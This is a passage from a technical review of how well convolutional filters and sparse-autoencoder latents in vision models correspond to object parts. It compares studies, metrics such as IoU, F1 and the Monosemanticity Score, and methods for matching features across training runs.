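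They also looked at single images instead of totals. On many images of a dog or a train, the best single filter for that object had no overlap with it, often because none of the filter's activations were strong enough to count. Filters were often shared here as well. For example, one fifth-layer filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

### Visual concepts: clusters instead of filters

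In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had already proposed that groups of filters represent parts. At each position of a layer, the activations of all the filters form a vector. Wang and colleagues collected these vectors from images of one object class, scaled them to the same length, and grouped similar ones into clusters, which they call visual concepts. A visual concept detects a part wherever the network's vector is close enough to the cluster's centre.

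The method forms the clusters without part labels. To evaluate them, Wang and colleagues labelled parts on six types of vehicle and found the best single filter and the best visual concept for each part. The table gives the mean average precision in VGG16 for five of the six vehicle types.

| Vehicle | Best single filter | Best visual concept |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane | 0.28 | 0.37 |
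| Bicycle | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the scores in both columns, but it doesn't explain the difference between them. In a separate test on cars, 64 clusters beat the single filters by 0.40 to 0.38, although the layer has 512 filters to choose from. A classifier trained with part labels on the same vectors reached 0.58, so the layer contains more information about parts than either single filters or clusters show.

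The labels probably suited the clusters. Wang and colleagues defined each part as one visual pattern, so a car's side mirror, side window and windscreen count as a single part when seen together from one angle. This definition is closer to what a cluster of similar vectors captures than to what most people mean by a part.

Visual concepts aren't pure part detectors either. Many respond to two, three or four parts that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows. Others respond to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. Wang and colleagues judged by inspection that about 70% of the clusters were visually consistent, compared with about 30% of the filters.

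### What the other filters respond to

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used human annotators to count the filters that are part detectors. This number can't be inferred from the number of detected parts, because one filter may detect several parts and most may detect none. The labels are also too incomplete to determine it. For each of AlexNet's 256 fifth-layer filters and each of the 16 object classes, an annotator looked at the ten images of the class that activated the filter most. If the highlighted regions covered the same thing in at least seven images, the annotator named it.

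| What the filter responds to | All filters | Filters that matter most for the class |
|---|---|---|
| A part | 7% | 40% |
| Something else, such as a colour or several parts together | 10% | 30% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Nothing consistent | 78% | 18% |

The right-hand column covers only the filters that most influence the prediction. To find them, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one filter's activations to zero at a time and recorded how much the class score fell. They found an average of nine such filters per class, out of 256. Removing all nine together lowered the score by 48.6 points from an average of 69.2, while removing the other 247 lowered it by 28.8.

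Among the nine most influential filters for an object class, about four respond to parts, compared with an expected 0.6 among nine filters picked at random. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this overlap between influential filters and part detectors may explain why Zeiler and Fergus, and separately Simonyan and co-authors, had the impression in 2014 that part detectors were common. The pictures in the 2014 papers showed real part detectors, but these are much rarer in the layer as a whole.

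Looking only at the strongest responses makes more parts appear to be detected. Annotators judged that 59 of the labelled parts had a filter that detected them, compared with 34 when measured by average precision. The annotators saw ten images per filter and class, while average precision accounts for every instance and every false alarm.

The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, including bicycle spokes, car grilles and the bellies of several animals. Four animal torsos counted as detected by average precision but not by human judgement, because the annotators preferred more exact names such as "back" and "belly".

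The 7% figure is uncertain. Two annotators split the classes between them, and when both judged the same class, they chose the same type of answer in 79% of cases. This is moderate agreement, because most answers were "no" and two people answering independently in the proportions of the table would agree about 62% of the time.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the annotators with Broden, a large set of labelled images that combines several datasets, including PASCAL-Part. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, of which 234 are parts. Most of the labels are exact masks.

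The method gives a filter no regression and no partners. For each filter, it finds the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions in all images exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above that level, M(x). It then compares this region with the concept's mask, L(x), over the whole dataset:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums are over the images x. A filter counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and its label is its highest-scoring concept.

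The score combines both questions about a feature, whether it fires on the part and whether it fires whenever the part is there. If P is the fraction of the filter's region that lies on the part, and R is the fraction of the part that the region covers, then

1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1.

A threshold of 0.04 is very low. Suppose a filter's region has 500 pixels, the part has 1,000, and they share 60. Then P is 12%, R is 6% and the score is 60/1,440 = 0.042, so the filter counts as a detector even though 88% of its region lies outside the part. Such a score can still be far above chance, since a randomly placed region would have a P of about 1% if the part covered 1% of the pixels.

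The fixed activation level also limits the score. Each filter's region covers 0.5% of the pixels overall. If a part covers 5%, the score can't exceed 0.1 even when the whole region lies on the part. The score is also limited when a part is much smaller than the region. It is therefore biased towards concepts that take up about as much space as the region.

Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human descriptions, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the results by type. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, people could interpret 194 of the 256 filters from their top image patches, and described 114 of these as objects and only 16 as parts. For the part filters, raters accepted the automatic label in 75% of cases and the human description in 88%.

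The 16 filters are about 6% of the layer. This is close to the 7% from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues but doesn't confirm it, because the two figures measure different things. The 7% is an average over object classes, so a filter that responds to cat heads and car wheels counts in both classes. Each of the 16 filters has one description for all images.

In Network Dissection's best control, Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's 256 filters with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. This reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. If low thresholds and a long list of concepts were enough to produce matches, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the filters did, so the filters' matches are mostly real, even if many are weak.

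In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes. They kept the top 1% of activations and used a segmentation network in place of human masks. Filters in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Filters two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, the most parts of any layer.

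This seems to conflict with Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who found that part detection improved up to the last convolutional layer. Network Dissection's labelling rule may explain the difference. It gives each filter only its best label, so a filter that overlaps slightly better with "horse" than with "horse's head" counts as an object detector. Average precision scores every part separately, so the same filter can count for both.

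### Filters trained to respond to one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to produce part detectors instead of searching for them. Their method adds a loss term for each filter in the top layers and needs no part labels. For an activation map with n by n positions, it defines n² templates, each with high values around one position and low values elsewhere, plus one template that is low everywhere. Training encourages the filter's map to match one of the peaked templates on images of a single category and the low template on images of other categories. The network also masks out activations far from the peak before passing the map on.

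The evaluation uses an adapted version of Network Dissection's score. A filter is associated with a part in an image if its overlap with that part exceeds 0.2. Each part gets a fraction, which is the share of images showing the part in which the filter is associated with it. The filter's part interpretability is the highest of these fractions. For example, a filter that overlaps enough with the head in 40 of the 50 images showing one, and has a lower fraction for every other part, scores 0.8. The table gives averages over all filters in the top layer, for networks that distinguish one animal category from other images.

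| Network | Ordinary filters | Part-specific filters |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |
| VGG16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |

The new filters also peak at a more consistent distance from landmarks on the object. On CUB, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the distance between a filter's peak and a landmark such as the head varies from image to image. In AlexNet, the standard deviation fell from 0.150 to 0.070 of the image diagonal with the new filters, or from about 48 to 22 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

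The change in accuracy depended on the task. VGG16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% for recognising one animal category on PASCAL-Part, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% for distinguishing six animals.

An ordinary VGG16 filter scores 0.495 here, which sounds much better than the figure of 7% of filters. The score is higher partly because Zhang and colleagues merged PASCAL-Part's labels into four or five large parts per animal, so the head includes the eyes, ears and nose. Each filter's score is also its best result over these parts, with no penalty for covering several at once. If a filter's region covered the entire animal in every image, and the torso always made up 45% of that area, its overlap with the torso would be 0.45 and the filter would score a perfect 1. Comparing ordinary with part-specific filters is more informative than the absolute scores because both were scored by the same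 rule.

### The same filter under different rules

The formula that relates overlap to P and R puts the three thresholds on one scale. If P and R are equal, both must reach the following value to meet each threshold.

| Study | Overlap required | P and R needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | above 0.04 over the whole dataset | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | above 0.2 in one image | 33% |
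| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues | at least 0.4 for one box | 57% |

The study that corrected the filters' boxes used the strictest threshold, which few filters would have passed without the correction. The most lenient threshold was used in the study that did nothing to improve the filters' detections.

Scores for detecting car wheels differ widely between two studies, probably more because of how each defines a hit than because of the networks used. Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.86 for their best single filter, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues reached only 0.39 even with combinations of about 16 filters. The networks differ, but in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' own test, VGG16 was only two points better than AlexNet on average. Wang and colleagues accepted any detection within 56 pixels of the labelled point, in crops whose shorter side was 224 pixels. A circle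 of that radius covers about a fifth of a square crop.

These problems don't make the measures themselves unsound. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by adding random labels and, separately, by deleting half of each concept's correct labels to see whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. The difficulty comes from using a threshold to turn scores into a count. Bau and colleagues found that changing their threshold changed the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. Comparisons between networks are therefore safer than statements such as "34 parts emerge".

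Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show that the same unit can look like a good or a poor detector depending on the measure used. They studied whole objects instead of parts. Of the 60 images that most activated one AlexNet unit, 59 were monarch butterflies, which suggests an excellent monarch detector. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the activation threshold to the level that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

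That last figure depends heavily on how rare monarchs are, since they made up only 0.17% of the 721,536 images. Even if a unit fired on every monarch and on just 1% of the other images, about 85% of the images it fired on would not show monarchs. Rarity affects the results for parts in the same way. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested each filter only on crops of the right object, where the part is common, so fewer than 34 parts would probably count as detected on whole photographs.

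## Do features of vision transformers correspond to parts?

Many recent image models are vision transformers. Unlike a convolutional filter, a feature in such a model isn't limited to a receptive field.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each patch's vector take in information from all the others. Most of these models also have a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information about the whole image.

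A feature calculated from the patch vectors still has an activation map, with one value per patch, so researchers can compute its part profile in the same four steps as before. But the value at the beak patch can depend on the tail, the branch or the sky. The map shows where the model holds the information, which isn't necessarily where the information came from. A feature calculated from the class token has no activation map.

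Single neurons are also harder to interpret in transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mixing more unrelated concepts than neurons in convolutional networks do. Much of the recent work therefore studies the latents of sparse autoencoders.

### Human descriptions of 6,600 latents

Kim and colleagues studied three transformers trained in different ways. One was trained to classify ImageNet images, CLIP to match images with captions, and DINOv2 on images without labels. Using ImageNet photographs, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer and required it to explain more than 85% of the variation in the layer's vectors.

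They first compared latents with neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from both kinds of feature and rated them without knowing which kind each display showed. A feature scored 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if it wasn't. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same task. They and the students both found latents significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some latents responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

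They then annotated 200 latents per layer, about 6,600 in total, which implies 11 layers per model. They assigned each latent to one of 11 categories: line, shape, colour, texture, semantic, object, background, positional, miscellaneous, polysemantic (several unrelated things) or uninterpretable.

Early layers mainly have latents for simple properties such as colours and lines, while latents for objects and other meaningful content become more common in later layers. The pattern is similar in all three models. Kim and colleagues publish the shares for each layer only as charts, without exact numbers, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size.

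Kim and colleagues describe this as a shift from colour towards object parts, but we can't tell how much of it involves parts because their "object" category includes the sky, the ground, a dog and a dog's nose. The category could therefore grow with depth because more latents respond to whole dogs, even if the number responding to noses stays the same. Some latents do respond to parts, such as one in layer 5 that fires on the foreheads of many different animals.

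Two of their examples trace which latents lead to a prediction. For a Granny Smith apple, latents for green come first, followed by round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and Granny Smith apples in layer 9. The step between colour and object is a shape. For a freight car, the latents that feed into the final one respond to graffiti, containers and wheels. Of these, only wheels are ordinary parts, and graffiti is a decoration that often appears on freight cars in ImageNet.

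The annotations also revealed two problems that patches cause for part profiles. One latent in the earliest layer fires on L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but not on the same corners when they are split between patches. If a latent for eyes behaved this way, cropping the photographs slightly differently would change its profile.

Positional latents fire at a fixed place in the image, such as one row or column of patches, whatever the image shows. If most birds in a dataset are near the centre of the photograph, a latent for the centre will put much of its heat on the belly, back and wings, and its profile will look like that of a body detector. Comparing the profile with that of a uniform heatmap wouldn't reveal the mistake. Kim and colleagues find these latents by measuring how well a patch's position predicts whether the latent fires there. Researchers could use this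 test to remove positional latents before computing profiles.

The study has some of the usual weaknesses of judging features by their strongest responses. The displays showed the patches, images and categories that most activated each latent. The researchers did the annotation themselves, although they checked each other's work. They assigned each latent only one category and did not record how its response was divided among parts.

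### Aircraft parts

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to connect latents with particular parts. The model was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, but the procedure would be the same for a transformer. Sharma trained the model to recognise 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, and took the 7 by 7 grid of vectors from its last stage. A sparse autoencoder then encoded each 768-dimensional vector using 8,192 latents.

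The dataset has no part labels, so Sharma named the latents by eye. For each latent, a program found the 50 test patches with the highest activations. Sharma inspected the 100 latents with the strongest top patches and chose eight that looked interpretable and covered a range of parts. To test whether those parts affected the prediction, Sharma blurred the 3 by 3 block of positions around each top patch and recorded how often the predicted family changed. As a control, Sharma blurred a block around a random position in the same image.

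| What the top patches mostly show | Share from the most common family | Predictions changed, block around the top patch | Predictions changed, random block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | 36% | 54% | 6% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 78% | 38% | 10% |
| Rear landing gear struts, with fuselage and engine areas | 100% | 24% | 2% |
| Wing and engine areas | 100% | 22% | 2% |
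| Windows of business jets | 90% | 16% | 6% |
| Windows of airliners | 78% | 12% | 6% |
| Struts between the wings of biplanes | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| Rear landing gear, with some engines | 100% | 4% | 2% |

On average, blurring the chosen block changed 22.0% of predictions, and blurring a random block changed 4.5%. Part of this gap probably comes from the control. A random block can fall on the sky, and blocks at the edge of the image are cut off, so random blocks average 7.4 positions instead of 9. A block on another part of the same aircraft would have been a better comparison.

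Removing the latents themselves had almost no effect. Sharma set each latent to zero across the whole image, and no prediction changed. For the flap track fairings, blurring the block lowered the score of the correct family by 5.85, while removing the latent lowered it by only 0.012. The score depends on that region of the image, but this latent accounts for very little of that dependence. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many latents and positions.

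None of the eight latents responded to only one part. The landing gear latents also fired on nearby engines or the lower fuselage, and the window latents also fired on the surrounding body of the aircraft. Blurring gives further evidence that these latents combine a part with its surroundings. Sharma found that blurring only the patch where a latent was most active lowered the latent's activation there by 0.31 on average, while blurring the whole block lowered it by 1.58.

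The names are also uncertain because some latents fired on only one family. All 50 top patches for one landing gear latent come from the Boeing 737, so we can't tell from them whether it would fire on the landing gear of an Airbus. The name "underside of a 737" would fit these patches equally well. Some of the 50 patches probably come from the same photograph, since the test set averages only about 14 photographs per family. The eight latents were also chosen for being interpretable, so they are weak evidence about the other 8,184.

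### Matching latents to labelled attributes

Klotz and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, then tested the latents against labels instead of naming them by eye. The labels were 312 attributes from CUB, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast, and 80 object categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Because the autoencoders were trained on class tokens, the latents have no location, and the test only covers which images they fire on.

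A latent is active in an image if its activation is above zero. For each latent and attribute, Klotz and colleagues calculate P, the fraction of images activating the latent that have the attribute, and R, the fraction of images with the attribute that activate the latent. The score is F₁ = 2PR/(P + R), and the simplest matching rule is to choose the latent with the highest score for each attribute.

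Their preferred rule allows a group of up to three latents and counts the group as firing if any member fires. They pick one latent, set aside the images it covers, and then look for another that fits the rest. Suppose ten images show a striped breast. Latent A fires on five of them and on no other images, which gives P = 1, R = 0.5 and a score of 0.67. Latent B fires on four of the other five and on one image without stripes. Together they fire on nine of the ten striped images and one wrong image, so P and R are both 0.9 and the score rises to 0.9.

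A larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. With groups of up to ten latents chosen to complement each other, one autoencoder with 2,048 latents scored 0.40 above the untrained baseline on COCO, compared with 0.16 when the group was the ten latents with the best individual scores. On CUB, all the autoencoders scored well below a classifier trained on the same vectors with the attribute labels, so the vectors contain a lot of information about the birds that doesn't appear in individual latents or small groups.

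A latent can match an attribute just because the two tend to occur together. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird at a time, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs of images. If the match is good, the latents for the added attribute switch on and those for the removed attribute switch off. The results depended on dictionary size and on how the autoencoder limits the number of active latents. The table shows this for CLIP on CUB, where they tested dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096.

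| Type of autoencoder | Size with the best match to labels | Result of the editing test |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 256 | Closely follows the matching score |
| BatchTopK (fixed average number of active latents) | 512 | Closely follows the matching score |
| TopK (fixed number per image) | 2,048 | Peaks at a small size, then drops sharply |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each latent) | 4,096 | Roughly stable |

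For TopK, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. On COCO, most types also did worse on the editing test at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. For CUB, the pattern may have as much to do with the amount of data as with the dictionaries. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, each with one class token, which isn't much for learning 4,096 latents. Klotz and colleagues suspect overfitting in two of the four types.

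They also varied the number of active latents per image from 8 to 128 in a TopK autoencoder with 1,024 latents. On CUB, the match to the labels was best with 16 or 32 active latents and much worse above that. On COCO, the match was steady up to 32 and then fell.

In one of their examples, the latents matched to "orange upperparts" had picked up the colour but not its position on the bird. Three of the four images that most strongly activated them lacked that label, because the orange was on the birds' underparts. The matching score penalises this, but the score alone doesn't show whether the problem is the wrong part, the wrong colour or a labelling mistake.

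### The Monosemanticity Score

Some evaluations don't use part or attribute labels at all. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. A separate image model turns each whole image into a vector, and s(n, m) is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m. The feature's activations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are a. The Monosemanticity Score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

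MS = Σ aₙaₘ · s(n, m) / Σ aₙaₘ.

The formula in their paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but their description and reported values, which reach 1.00, fit the weighted average.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Pach, Karthik and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority choice matched the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was about 56%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

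In CLIP, ordinary neurons scored about 0.01, while latents in most of the larger autoencoders averaged around 0.2 in the later layers. These scores depend on which model measures similarity. The same neurons scored 0.48 when similarity was measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2.

Sparser autoencoders scored higher. The average was 0.37 with one active latent per image and 0.07 with 50, but the sparser version explained only 31% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, compared with 75% for the other. On Klotz and colleagues' attributes, however, an intermediate number of active latents was best. They also found that the average Monosemanticity Score changed little when they replaced trained autoencoders with untrained ones or with random activations. That score was designed to compare single features, so this is mainly a reason not to use its average to rate a whole autoencoder.

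The main problem with using the score to study parts is that it compares whole images and ignores where in the image a latent responds. Suppose three latents fire equally strongly on the same ten goldfinch photographs, one because of the head, one because of the wing and one because of the thistles the birds are sitting on. If every pair of photographs has a similarity of 0.8, all three latents score 0.8.

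A latent that detects heads in general would score lower. If it fires on five goldfinches and five owls, and the similarity between a goldfinch photograph and an owl photograph is 0.2, then 20 of the 45 pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and 25 have 0.2. The score is 0.47, even though the latent responds to a head every time. The latent that Kim and colleagues found for the foreheads of different animals would probably score lower for the same reason. A high score is better evidence that a latent responds to one kind of scene or animal than that it responds to one part.

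*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) also leaves out location. It compares class-token latents from DINOv2 with the tree of categories behind ImageNet. For each latent, it finds the smallest branch containing every category the latent fires on, and calculates the fraction of that branch's categories that activate it. Ninety latents in layer 36 fired on several categories and on every category in their branch, such as whales or woodwind instruments. A latent could get a perfect score for whales by responding to tails, to whole bodies or to the sea around them. The paper shows heatmaps for some examples but doesn't measure which parts they cover.

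### A latent that is 45% head

Suppose a latent in a bird model has a part profile of 45% head, 40% wing and 15% background. Its best match is the head, although more than half of its response is elsewhere. Its effective number of parts is 2.7. A latent with 45% on the head and 5% on each of 11 other parts would have the same best match, but its effective number of parts would be 7.4.

A small change in the profile can also change the best match. If someone redraws the border between the head and the body, and 3% of the heat moves from the head to the wing, the profile becomes 42% head and 43% wing, and the latent is now labeled a "wing latent".

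None of the five studies computes a profile over all labelled parts. The table shows what each would probably record for a latent like this one.

| Study | What it records | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One category for each latent | "Object" or "polysemantic", depending on the top patches |
| Sharma | A description of the top 50 patches | "Heads", perhaps with a note about wings |
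| Klotz and colleagues | The best latent or group for each attribute | A match for a head attribute, a wing attribute or both |
| Pach, Karthik and colleagues | The similarity of the activating images | One number, with no part |
| Olson and colleagues | The branch of categories that activate the latent | "Bird" or a group of species |

What the top 50 patches show depends largely on how strongly the latent responds to each part. Suppose the latent fires on 1,000 patches, of which 450 show heads, 400 show wings and 150 show background. If all the activations are similarly strong, the top 50 will include about 22 heads, 20 wings and 8 background patches, and the mixture will be obvious. If the responses to heads are slightly stronger than the rest, all 50 patches may show heads, and nobody will notice the wings.

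Matching by attribute can hide the mixture in another way. Suppose a class-token latent responds to red and fires on 100 photographs, of which 45 show a red head, 40 show a red wing and 15 have red only in the background. If the dataset has 50 birds with red heads and 50 others with red wings, the latent scores 0.60 for "red head" and 0.53 for "red wing". It could be the best match for both attributes, and the average over attributes would then include two reasonable matches from this one latent. The results would not show the response to red backgrounds, because no attribute describes them.

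Researchers could compute full profiles for many of these latents without collecting new labels, because Kim and colleagues' autoencoders give a value for every patch of an ImageNet photograph and PartImageNet++ has part outlines for the same categories. Parts smaller than a 16-pixel patch, such as a bird's eye, would still be hard to separate from their surroundings.

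## How can two features be compared by the parts they respond to?

Part profiles can be used to compare very different features, such as a convolutional filter and a sparse autoencoder latent, even if they come from different networks. Each profile lists a feature's average heat share for each part, and you can measure the distance between two profiles that cover the same parts. Qi and colleagues instead compared features by correlating their heatmaps. The two methods can give opposite results for the same pair of features.

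### Distances between part profiles

Suppose three features have these profiles over beak, wing and context:

f = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), g = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), h = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

Here f and g look like beak features, while h responds mostly to the surroundings.

Total variation adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(part) − q(part)|.

The distance between two profiles is the share of heat that would have to move to turn one into the other. Turning f into g means moving 0.1 of the heat from the beak to the wing, and turning f into h means moving 0.6 from the beak to context. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no part in common.

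Cosine similarity multiplies the shares part by part and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(p, q) = Σ p(part) · q(part) / (√Σ p(part)² · √Σ q(part)²).

It is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with no part in common. Large shares dominate it because of the multiplication.

Jensen–Shannon divergence uses entropy, H:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½ · (H(p) + H(q)).

This is the same difference used to distinguish split features from switching ones, but computed over two features instead of a set of images. Its exponential is the effective number of distinct profiles, which is 1 if the profiles are identical and 2 if they share no parts.

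| Pair | Total variation | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Distinct profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f and g | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| f and h | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.253 | 1.29 |

The measures treat small shares differently. The profiles (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have a total variation of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, almost the same values as for f and g. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.069, ten times that of f and g, because each feature has heat on a part where the other has none. With blurry heatmaps, a small share on a part is often spill from a neighbouring part, so total variation is usually the safer choice.

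None of the three measures accounts for which parts are close together. Moving 0.1 of the heat from the beak to the forehead changes them as much as moving it from the beak to the tail, if the shares are otherwise equal. Merging the head labels first avoids this. Another option is the earth mover's distance, which multiplies each portion of heat by the distance it must move.

Cosine similarity can also be high for unrelated profiles, because shares are never negative and large parts collect heat from almost every feature. A value of 0.8 means little until you know the typical value for randomly chosen pairs of features.

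### Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel

Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether a species' five x-features respond in different places, which the training method doesn't enforce. They treated each heatmap as a list of pixel values, and calculated the correlation between every pair of x-features over the dataset. These correlations form a matrix P with ones on the diagonal. Two orthogonality scores summarise it:

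O1 = ‖P‖ − √n,  O2 = −log det P.

Here n is the number of features, ‖P‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and det is the determinant. Both scores are 0 if no heatmaps are correlated, and higher values mean more overlap. For two features whose heatmaps have a correlation of 0.5, the norm is √(1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.581, so O1 = 1.581 − 1.414 = 0.167. The determinant is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so O2 = 0.288.

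O2 reacts more strongly to near-duplicates. As the correlation of two features approaches 1, O1 rises only to 0.586, while O2 grows without limit.

O1 scores are easier to interpret when converted into a typical correlation r, using O1 = √(n + n(n − 1)r²) − √n. The last column of this table gives r for the results on CUB. The conversion is approximate because the scores are averages over 200 species.

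| Features | O1 | O2 | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-features | 0.66 | 2.43 | 0.41 |
| Plain network | 0.98 | 4.91 | 0.52 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 0.88 | 3.51 | 0.49 |
| Autoencoder trained only to reconstruct | 0.63 | 2.39 | 0.40 |
| Units of the layer selected by Lasso | 1.21 | 3.99 | 0.38 |

The autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the layer has slightly less overlap than the x-features, but it doesn't explain the classifier well. When the autoencoder's approximation replaced the classifier's score, the predicted species stayed the same in only 69% of test cases. It stayed the same almost every time with the x-features, the plain network and the stacked autoencoder, and the x-features overlap least of these three.

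Lasso, which selects a few of the layer's own units, has the worst O1 but the lowest typical correlation. It selected about eight units per species in a 30-species test, and O1 rises with the number of features even if their correlations stay the same. O1 scores for sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

A typical correlation of 0.41 still means considerable overlap between x-features. Some pairs, or the x-features of some species, must overlap much more than others, because if every pair were correlated at 0.41, O2 would be only 1.14, less than half its actual value.

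On the room photographs, O1 was 0.23 for the x-features and 0.35 for the plain network, although the two had nearly the same locality.

The amount of background in the image also affects the correlations. For example, a bird might fill 20 of the 100 positions in a grid, and two features might each respond evenly to 10 of those 20, with 5 in common. Their heatmaps correlate at 0.44 over the whole grid but at 0 over the bird alone, because the shared empty background counts as agreement. If the features instead divide the bird without overlap, the correlation over the bird alone is −1. Both scores would then be the same as for duplicate features, since for two features they depend only on the squared correlation.

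### Why profiles and heatmaps can disagree

Suppose one feature responds only to the tip of a wing and another only to the base of the same wing. CUB has only one label per wing, so the two features have the same profile, and the total variation between their profiles is 0. But their heatmaps don't overlap. If each heatmap covers 2 positions out of 100, their correlation is −0.02, which makes the features look unrelated.

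The opposite can happen at the border between two labels. Two blurry heatmaps may be almost identical, except that one is centred just on the beak side of the border and the other just on the forehead side. The first could have a profile of 60% beak and 40% forehead, and the second 40% beak and 60% forehead. The total variation between the profiles would then be 0.2, even though the heatmaps are almost perfectly correlated.

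Averaging over images can also hide a difference between two features. One feature might respond to the beak on males and the wing on females, while the other does the opposite. If the sexes are equally common, both profiles are half beak and half wing, but the features never respond to the same part of the same bird. To detect this, you can calculate the total variation distance between the two features' part probabilities in each image and average the results. In this example the average is 1, even though the distance between the profiles is 0.

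Neither profiles nor heatmaps show what a feature responds to within a part. Suppose one feature responds to the colour of the beak and another to its length. Both heatmaps may lie entirely on the beak and be identical once each is divided by its total, which removes the strength of the activation. But the first feature activates strongly for red beaks and the second for long ones, so if colour and length are unrelated across the dataset, their activations will be too. A comparison of two features should therefore also include the correlation of their activations across images.

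### Matching features from separate training runs

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, starting from different random values. Latent 500 in one run has no particular relation to latent 500 in the other, so comparing the runs requires matching their latents. Each latent has a direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The Hungarian algorithm pairs every latent in one run with exactly one in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity of the paired directions.

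*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) used this matching to test a new training method, ConSDL, which solves a small optimisation problem for every input, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder calculates its activations in a single step. The evaluation measures the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs' directions and the average correlation of their activations. Across two vision and two language models, ConSDL averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for activations, compared with 0.71 and 0.57 for six types of sparse autoencoder.

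They also matched latents without using directions. They recorded each latent's average activation on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then paired latents with similar records. The table shows results for CLIP with 12,288 latents and three training runs.

| Method | Directions, matched by direction | Directions, matched by images | Activations, matched by direction | Activations, matched by images |
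|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

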